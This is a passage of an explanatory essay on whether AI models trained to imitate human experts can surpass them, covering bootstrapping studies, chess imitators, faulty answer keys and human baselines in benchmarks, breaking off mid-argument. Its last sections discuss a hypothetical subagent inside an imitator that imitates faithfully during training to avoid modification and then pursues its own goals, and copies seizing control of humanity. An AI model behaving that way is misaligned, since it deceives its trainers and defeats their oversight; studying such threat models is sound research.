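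The model also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express. This is why a model of the group's average rating did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 versus 0.35). Averaging 29 people had already removed much of their inconsistency (Rₛ rose to 0.89), but it kept the useful departures from a weighted sum that the psychologists shared (C rose to 0.13). An imitator therefore helps most when it copies one noisy person, and less when a large panel is available.

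Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that a model fitted to several judges will still use poor weights if the judges "have common misconceptions". The model removes the quirks of individual judges but keeps their shared errors, as a panel does.

Some individual models beat the whole panel, but nobody could have picked them without knowing the diagnoses. The most consistent psychologists were no more accurate than the others. Psychologists who agreed closely with the group had models about as good as the group's average, while those who disagreed had models either much better or much worse.

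### Do the models usually win?

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind, covering 52 tasks from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. The models were more accurate than the people in 42 of the tasks, and their correlation with the truth was 0.07 higher on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices, who were mostly students, but only 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may be no gain for the average expert.

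Correcting for measurement error raised the overall gain to 0.23 and made it slightly larger for experts than for novices. However, Kaufmann and Wittmann could make this correction only for a smaller set of tasks, and the corrected figure estimates the gain with perfect measurements. Earlier reviews also found that the models usually did better than the people they copied, though results differed greatly between tasks.

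One exception is Doherty and Roose's study of insurance managers, whose judgments the formulas reproduced rather poorly. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, the formulas were less accurate than the managers by 0.08, so some of what the formulas failed to capture must have been the managers' skill.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much consistency is worth on its own. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had combined each candidate's ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced this step with random weights between 0 and 0.5, using either the same seven weights for every candidate or new weights for each one. They repeated both versions 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later performance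 ratings.

| Correlation with later job performance | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for both samples from Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did barely better than someone who changed the weights at random from one candidate to the next.

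This works because all the weights were positive and all seven qualities count in a candidate's favour. If the seven ratings correlate with one another at 0.5, for example, a typical set of random weights gives totals that correlate at about 0.98 with a plain sum. The exact weights then hardly matter, as long as they are the same for every candidate.

People also produced the seven ratings, and the formulas only replaced the step of combining them, so the result doesn't show that expertise is useless in hiring. The psychologists had assessed only about 8 to 14 candidates each on average, so the inconsistency includes differences between psychologists. A model of a single psychologist would remove only that person's own inconsistency.

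### Why copying the average can't beat the best expert

A neural network can imitate more than a weighted sum can, and may pick up the unusual combinations of facts that Goldberg's models lost. But it can also reproduce an expert's inconsistency, because training it to predict answers teaches it how often each answer occurs. If experts give answer A to a type of question 40% of the time, the network's training error is lowest when it gives A a probability of 40%.

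*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network trained on several experts can't do better than the best of them if it draws its answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned. The proof assumes that the training data are unlimited, that all the experts face the same kinds of question, and that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given one.

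1. Let fᵢ(y) be the probability that expert i gives answer y to a certain question. With k experts, the trained network gives y with the average probability, [f₁(y) + … + fₖ(y)] / k.
2. Give each answer a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To find an expert's expected score, multiply each answer's probability by its score and add up the results.
3. The network's expected score is the same sum with the average probabilities, so it equals the average of the experts' expected scores. This is true for every question, and therefore for the whole test.
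4. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so the network's score is never higher than the best expert's.

For example, if three experts are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the network is right 60% of the time, which is better than the weakest expert but worse than the strongest.

The assumption that every expert answers every kind of question matters. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each scores 60% on a test that covers both equally. If each writes 90% of the training answers in their own field, a network trained to imitate them is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in both fields. It beats both experts' overall score of 60% because most of the training answers come from each expert's stronger field.

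### Choosing the most probable answer

A network that imitates people can do better than them by always choosing its most probable answer instead of sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose 40% of players choose the right move in a chess position, and 10% choose each of six wrong moves. A network that has learned these probabilities will be right 40% of the time if it samples, but every time if it plays the most probable move.

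Low-temperature sampling covers the range between these two. The user chooses a "temperature" T, and the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they are squared, so 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01. After rescaling, the right move has a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. This rises toward 100% as T approaches zero.

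Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the experts. It removes idiosyncratic errors, but it makes the network always repeat any shared error that is more common than the right answer. If 50% of the players make the same wrong move and 40% choose the right one, the most probable move is always wrong. Sampling moves in proportion to how often the players chose them would find the right move 40% of the time.

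An imitator can also remove one expert's occasional mistakes. If the expert answers a question correctly 60% of the time and the mistakes vary, an imitator that picks the most probable answer will pick the right one. Goldberg's models had the same effect when they removed a psychologist's inconsistency. But the imitator will still copy errors the expert makes every time, such as Boris's overestimates.

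### Chess players as teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free chess server. They trained three networks to predict the next character in the written record of a game, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. They did not give the networks the rules of chess or a picture of the board. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

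With the temperature close to zero, the networks trained only on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither network exceeded the best players in its training data, as the proof predicts.

The improvement came mainly from a few positions. For the network limited to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network's moves matched the engine's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. We'd expect this if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but occasionally make a serious blunder that others wouldn't make in the same position.

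The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the errors of these stronger players are less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player falls short of a 2000 player because of missing knowledge, which others rated 1500 also lack. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits.

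This evidence is suggestive but weak. Moves also scatter less when more players find the right one, so low scatter could reflect either shared errors or shared good play. A simpler explanation for why all three networks ended up near 1500 may be that a network of this size can't play any better without seeing the board.

A more recent chess imitator gives some support to the idea of a limit in the network. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network about four times as large on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. It always plays its most probable move and reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200, a minimum 400 points higher, raised the network's rating by only 53 points, to 1890. Badanin notes that networks like this, which don't calculate ahead, still make tactical errors that an engine with search would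 avoid. Stockfish's scale differs from the Lichess one, so these figures don't show whether the network was better than its players.

Badanin also removed some errors before training by cutting off each game once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. This kept 94% of the moves in blitz games. The filter is sensible because Anderson and colleagues found that amateurs' errors rise sharply in the last ten seconds. It removes mistakes that better averaging might not, because hurried players may well overlook the same things.

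### When experts share their misconceptions

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts, whose knowledge they could control, to study when a model can outperform the experts it learns from. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave each expert some true and some false beliefs about them, and trained language models on the text the experts produced.

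In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The true answer was usually the most probable, even though only about a fifth of the experts knew it, because it was the only answer on which many of them agreed.

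Abreu and colleagues point out that people's errors are rarely this independent, because those who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. A model can still outperform everyone if people write mostly about what they know, like the lawyer and the doctor above. In a simulation where each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, models were almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about other subjects. With real text, the benefit depends on how often people write confidently about things they don't understand.

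A model can also combine facts known by different experts. If one expert knows where a person works and another knows where that employer is based, the model can name the city. This goes beyond removing errors, because no vote among the experts would have produced the answer. Abreu and colleagues found that models answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The share rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

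Researchers disagree about how similar the mistakes of imperfect demonstrators are. According to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), there are usually few ways to do a task perfectly but many ways to do it moderately well, so the behaviour of weaker demonstrators varies more. But its demonstrators were software agents that were trained separately and stopped early, with no common schooling or textbooks that could give them the same misconceptions. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from demonstrators of unknown skill, assumes the opposite: all demonstrators share the same good and bad behaviour and differ only in how much of each they show. If that is true, choosing the most common action fails wherever the bad behaviour is more common.

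In that case the learner needs some information about results. *Going Beyond Expert Performance* adds reinforcement learning, which can use rewards to discard poor behaviour even if many demonstrators share it. Goldberg's formula based on actual diagnoses could similarly correct weights that most of the psychologists got wrong.

### Training on written solutions

Chess moves and diagnoses are short answers, but developers also train language models on complete worked solutions. Recent experiments suggest that correct solutions by human experts are not the best material for this training.

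Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former maths competitors, now students, professors and engineers, to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. They used these solutions to fine-tune, or train a little further, an existing language model with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on solutions to the same problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a "reasoning model" that writes out long chains of thought. They tested both versions on 256 competition problems.

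| Source of the 50 solutions | Correct with one answer | Correct with the most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, original version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human experts, after three revisions | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Reasoning model, right final answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model, wrong final answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |

The model learned much more from the reasoning model's solutions than from the human ones, and whether the reasoning model's final answers were right made no clear difference. Taking the most common of 64 answers improved every version, so a large part of each version's error was random variation between its answers. But the versions trained on human solutions still did worse with 64 answers than the others did with one.

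Du and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people usually write up a solution after they have found it, so they present the conclusion before the supporting steps and leave out how they discovered it. Second, several people wrote the solutions in different styles, and 50 examples may be too few to learn from such a mixture. In their last revision, the volunteers put the steps in the order someone might discover them, but this didn't help. Having another language model edit the solutions raised the score to between 8% and 10%, perhaps because it made the style more uniform.

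*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A 2-billion-parameter model solved 17% of a set of competition problems after training on correct human solutions. It solved 19% after training on a larger model's solutions with wrong final answers, and 23% after training on that larger model's solutions with correct final answers.

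A solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly sound. The researchers read ten of the larger model's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten solutions with right answers were fundamentally flawed. But solutions that were wrong throughout harmed the student model. It solved 18% of the test problems when they made up a quarter of its training set and 8% when they made up all of it.

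The proposed explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. To test this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter model improved from 30% to 37%, its best result with any of the training sets. But paraphrasing made the text only about 3% less surprising to the model by the researchers' measure, so some other change, such as clearer steps, might explain part of the gain.

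*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compares human and model solutions to 4,895 difficult problems and finds that both are often correct but use systematically different strategies. A correct human solution may therefore rely on a step that the expert finds easy but the model can't carry out.

These experiments show that a human solution can be correct and still be a poor target for imitation, and that a few slips in a long derivation may matter less than its form. But they used far smaller models than today's leading ones, and they measured whether a model learned to reason, not whether it learned particular facts. They don't show that errors in human solutions are harmless, since good form doesn't help when a model learns a fact from a faulty source.

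### Errors that someone has already corrected

Experts sometimes find and correct a published error, but the original text remains in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) studied this using corrections to European Union laws. The EU publishes a correction as a separate document and leaves the original unchanged. For example, the French version of one directive required firms to keep certain records for at least one year, when it should have said two.

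Gracia looked for the corrected passages in a public collection of EU laws used to train language models. Of the 2,082 errors he could check, 1,989 (95.5%) were still uncorrected. In a random sample of 100, he classified 46 as serious because they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule.

He then wrote 59 questions about serious errors and put them to five language models without giving them any documents. In 167 of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the original nor the corrected version. In the rest, they gave the wrong version 57 times (45%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 31% to 60%, because there were few questions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. On three questions, all five models gave the wrong version, so a vote among them wouldn't have revealed the error.

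A rate of 45% is about what random picking between the two versions would give, so it doesn't show that the models prefer the error. Gracia also couldn't show that the models' answers came from the collections he had examined. A model trained on legal texts was no more likely to choose the erroneous passages than the general model it was based on.

The study has other weaknesses. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and classification, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool he used. The five models didn't include the strongest ones available in October 2026, and they had no access to a search engine, which might have found the corrections.

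Another of Gracia's tests helps explain the errors. He showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and adding the name of the law made no difference. But when he labeled each version with its date and marked one as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. They could use these labels, but couldn't tell from the wording alone which version had been superseded. Gracia suggests adding such labels to training documents, though he tested them only in the questions.

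## How do faulty references distort comparisons between AI and people?

The experiments with competition problems showed that a flawed solution can still be useful for training. In a test, however, every model that answers a question correctly loses a mark if the reference answer is wrong. The effect on scores is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose the reference is right with probability q, the model is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The model matches the reference when both are right, which has probability pq. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Adding the two gives

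measured accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When q = 0.9, the score is 0.1 + 0.8p, so a perfect model scores 90%. Models that are right 95% and 85% of the time score 86% and 78%, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight. A test then needs about 60% more questions to tell them apart as reliably. If a question has many possible wrong answers, two wrong answers rarely match and the score is close to pq.

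The formula no longer holds if the model and the reference share errors. Let d be the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer. For yes-or-no questions,

measured accuracy = p + q − 1 + 2d

Suppose an answer key has ten errors in 100 questions. One model answers 95 questions correctly, and its errors are independent of the key's, so we expect it to score about 86. Another answers only 88 correctly, but its 12 mistakes include all ten of the key's, so it loses marks only for the other two and scores 98.

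Shared errors can also favour people over AI. An expert from the same field as the author of the key probably has some of the same misconceptions. An expert who answers 90 questions correctly and shares five of the key's ten errors scores 90, while the first model scores 86 despite making half as many mistakes. A model that has learned the same misconceptions from the field's textbooks would get the same advantage as the expert.

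A score can't differ from the true accuracy by more than the key's error rate, 1 − q, because matching a correct reference is the same as being right. This limit keeps the distortion small when the key has few errors, but allows a large one on a set like HLE-Physics, where at least 43% of the questions were defective.

### Which people count as "human level"?

Even with a perfect answer key, the result depends on which human performance the model has to match. For example, the same three experts, each right 70% of the time and erring independently, can supply very different baselines.

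| Human baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One typical expert | 70% |
| Majority vote of the three | 78% |
| Best of the three on each question | 97% |
| Successful attempts only | 100% |

A model that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than a typical expert but less accurate than the experts' vote. The 97% figure is the chance that at least one expert is right, and it is a realistic standard only if someone can then recognise the right answer.

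Using a panel's combined judgment as the reference can also make a model look better. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, an AI judge scored the same 168 images as the four human annotators. The paper measures agreement by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58, about the same as the average of 0.53 between two annotators. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.73, higher than for any pair of annotators. A majority verdict is easier to match because it contains less individual noise, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the judge was better than the people. Comparing everyone with an average is fairer. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three.

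### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares them with people by task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. An AI usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

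Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If t = h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

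To find t, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR records their screens. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. For 21 tasks in the original set, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

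Kwa and colleagues don't count failed attempts towards a task's length, partly because they would have needed many more attempts to work out how people's chance of success grows with time. They add that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the field.

Leaving out people's failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten people try a task. Four finish it in 2, 2, 4 and 4 hours, and six give up after five hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours, although most people had not finished after five. An AI that fails this task appears unable to do a 2.8-hour task, so its horizon comes out too low. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

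Other choices make the horizon look longer. The participants don't know the project they are working on, and METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. In the small comparison mentioned earlier, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If that range held generally, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The measured times also include reading instructions, which took up 25% to 75% of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes in a sample of recordings.

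In a later note on the limits of the measure, METR estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise its estimates of task length by about 25%. Such choices matter less for the trend, because time horizons have grown from seconds to hours and a constant percentage error leaves the growth rate unchanged.

### The participants' own horizon

Kwa and colleagues also scored the human participants as if they were AI models. Their horizon was only about 90 minutes, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that, at about 110 minutes. People can fall short on a scale based on their own working times because their failures lower their horizon but don't increase the lengths assigned to the tasks.

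Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low. They mainly wanted successful attempts, and their payment scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, accepts that the incentives were poor but argues for using the human results anyway. Nobody knows whether people could complete half of all month-long tasks of this kind, so a fixed 50% may demand more of AI than of people. The post proposes the task length at which the AI's curve crosses the human one. Setting the two curves equal gives

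log t = (β_AI × log h_AI − β_people × log h_people) / (β_AI − β_people)

GPT-5 was more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. This crossing point was about twice GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. The crossing point had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

Part of this rapid growth comes from the denominator. The AI models' success fell more steeply with task length than people's did, but the difference was shrinking. As the two slopes become equal, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows towards infinity, even if the AI's horizon hardly changes. According to an addendum to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively reached the human slope.

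The result therefore depends heavily on how often people succeed at long tasks, where giving up early distorts the data most. The fitted human curve puts that success rate at only 22% for 16-hour tasks. The post projected that AI would overtake people at every task length by September 2026 if that figure is right, and by April 2027 if motivated people would have managed 80%. Both projections extrapolate a curve based on few models. METR's measure leaves out real human failures, while the alternative counts failures that the payment scheme encouraged. New attempts by people with a good reason to persist would help resolve the dispute more than another formula would.

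METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, but AI models are now almost too capable for that set too. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Shorter estimates were already imprecise. For example, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR also notes that it estimated the lengths of most of the longer tasks without any human attempts.

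Task length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Best attempts and teams

The best-attempt baseline in *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, is more demanding. The person or AI under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. The organisers recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and paid them to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They did not let the experts use AI to design experiments.

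A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best expert needs to reach a certain score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 GPU hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it beat the best expert attempts.

The comparison favoured the people, because the organisers averaged six runs of each model but used only the best human run. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical expert was therefore probably larger than 2.3. But two or three people per task are too few to show what the best researchers in the field could do.

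An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, while a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. *TasteVal* suggests that AI might do considerably better if it could spend as much as the experts.

A typical person is an easier target than a top performer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person tested in a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that person on 96% of the levels, but this doesn't show how it compares with the most efficient players.

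The forecasting platform Metaculus compares teams of professional forecasters and bots by scoring their forecasts against actual events, so the results don't depend on an expert's answer key. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that ten professionals and the ten best bots were statistically tied on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The spring 2026 result was similarly close, but about a year before that, the gap had been 20 points.

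Teams gain more from averaging when their members' errors are less alike, so a team of bots can tie a team of forecasters even if a typical bot is not as accurate as a typical forecaster, or is more accurate. Suppose the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and the bots' errors 0.6. By the earlier formula, averaging ten members leaves 37% of one forecaster's error variance but 64% of one bot's. The teams would then tie only if a single bot had about 42% less error variance than a single forecaster. If the bots' errors were less alike than the forecasters', a tie would instead mean that a single bot had more error variance.

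### Matching researchers' preferences

Some work has no outcome to check against, so expert opinion has to serve as the reference. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

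Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only preferences that a researcher held with "strong" confidence after discussion, which raised agreement to 68%. They also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each labelled with one researcher's preference.

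Baig and colleagues estimated human performance using scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person behind the label. For each proposal, they drew one of these two researchers' scores at random, then checked whether the proposal preferred in the label had the higher score. It did 77% of the time, across the 85 pairs they could check. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

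The 77% is not the highest possible score. Suppose that every pair has a truly better proposal, and that the labels and the other researchers are right equally often, with independent errors. Then

0.77 = q² + (1 − q)²

and q is about 0.87. A perfect judge would score 87%. The labels are probably more accurate than the other researchers' scores, because Baig and colleagues filtered only the labels for confidence. Labels that are right 95% of the time and researchers who are right 80% of the time would also agree on 77% of pairs. Under either assumption, a model that scores 60% is really right 61% to 64% of the time, so random label errors explain little of its shortfall. If the researchers share misconceptions, however, their agreement overstates how often they are right.

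### What can a score below chance mean?

The lowest-scoring model in August matched about 41% of the labels. Sarah Wang (November 2026) then tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Random errors in the labels can't produce such a result on their own. We can rewrite the formula for yes-or-no questions as

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (2q − 1)(p − 0.5)

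If more than half the labels are right, 2q − 1 is positive, so label errors move every score towards 50% but never past it.

A score like 41% is more likely due to luck. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, we'd expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range they found. So even Fable 5's lead could be luck, although its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time.

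A model can also score below chance because it consistently values something that the researchers don't. Baig and colleagues generated each proposal in response to a question, and told the researchers not to focus on how well it answered that question. The models saw the same instruction but still gave the question too much weight. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs.

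A model with a low score can't have better judgment than the researchers unless the labels are very poor, because wrong labels can lower its score by no more than the share of labels that are wrong. If 13% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 41% can be right at most 54% of the time, even if it gives the correct answer wherever the label is wrong.

A low score on *TASTE* may still be weak evidence of how well a model does research. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on *TASTE*, but it roughly matched the best expert attempts on four *TasteVal* tasks, where results decide the score, with a multiplier of 1.12. The two tests measure different skills, because choosing between proposals on paper involves predicting which will work, while a *TasteVal* researcher can try an idea and abandon it.

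### What test reports leave out

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how the testers obtained it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. For a human baseline, it asks developers to report

- who the participants were and how the developers recruited them,
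- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's,
- how the developers elicited their performance, which should reveal incentives like those in METR's payment scheme.

If there is no human baseline, the developers should explain why and offer another comparison. They should also report how closely human graders agreed, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or with other automatic graders. The standard covers quality control for the grading criteria, but its checklist doesn't include an estimate of how many reference answers are wrong. Without that estimate, readers can't correct a score for those errors.

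More general guidance followed in 2026. After a public consultation, a group called Evals-Consensus recommended shared practices for building, documenting and reporting evaluations, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

Current practice falls far short of these standards, at least for benchmarks that ask questions about images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. Only one report stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

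Kang and colleagues then measured how much these details matter by having 153 people answer questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. People answered 67% correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who had unlimited time.

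The number of answer options also affected people's accuracy. Most of the experiment offered two per question. On a subset of questions that originally had more, restoring the other options lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.

Even with unlimited viewing time, participants in the new study did not always match the published human scores. For V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the original report gives human accuracy as 99%, but the new participants reached 61% on a sample of the benchmark's questions. They saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to make out. A model that scores 70% on V* would be 9 points above the new human baseline but 29 points below the original one.

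## Is one person's behaviour a safe target for an AI to copy?

A human baseline gives an AI a level of skill to reach. Some alignment researchers also want a person's behaviour to limit what an AI does. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano discusses the simplest proposal of this kind, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. A person can't be in an AI's situation, so Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control.

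The argument that a copycat is safe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The copy does nothing the person would not do.
2. The person would not cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore the copy will not cause a catastrophe.

Christiano finds this protection unusually simple and robust, though he eventually rejects the idea. The conclusion follows only if both premises always hold, and neither people nor copies are that reliable.

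Cohen and Hutter, defending imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, make only the narrower claim that an advanced imitator would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction, because that would make it a very poor imitation of a person.

Nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so we can't learn from history what people would do if they could. Most people would probably refuse to let everyone die, but a copy of an ambitious person might become a tyrant. If the copy is no more capable than the person, it would fail to take control for the same reason people have, and its weakness would protect us more than its good character. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls this limit on capability the basic problem with imitation. Removing an expert's random mistakes, as in the chess experiments, raises the limit only somewhat.

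### Could the copy learn something other than the person?

Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe how part of an imitator could take over its behaviour. One, from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a network containing a "subagent", a part with its own goals. The subagent would realise that training will change it if the network predicts people badly, so it would let the network imitate well until training ended, and then pursue its goals. During training, the network's answers would look the same as an honest imitator's.

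Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent could help predict people without believing that its choices affect anything outside the computation. They also point out that the network must contain another part that works out what a human would do. During training the subagent only ever approves that part's answer, and a constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually remove the subagent. They concede that this is not a "knockdown argument", because the two parts might share parameters.

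The point about beliefs seems weaker for language models. A system that imitates human writing has to predict texts about how AI training works, so it has access to the relevant facts. The argument that training would gradually remove the subagent doesn't depend on what the subagent believes.

In 2019, David Krueger raised a different worry, that a learner might adopt the description "achieve this goal in the best possible way" because it is simpler than "achieve this goal as a human would", and then plan far more ruthlessly than any person. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data rule this out, because no human has ever planned that way.

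Krueger and Michael Cohen had already discussed this in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post in which Cohen proposed using human imitations to prevent dangerous AI. Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks that learn in jumps. Such a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between.

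Cohen thought that people are weak, conservative and lazy planners, and that a good copy would be too. If so, some human failings help make the copy safe. A copy that always chooses the person's most probable action may do nothing unusual at any single step, but over a thousand steps it will be more consistent than any person. The argument for safety relies on how people behave, and nobody has observed a person who never slips, so the argument may not apply to such a copy.

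### One lapse in a million

Suppose a careful person makes one dangerous lapse in every million decisions. At one decision a minute, eight hours a day, that is about one lapse in six years. Now suppose a million copies of this person make 1,000 decisions each. The expected number of lapses is

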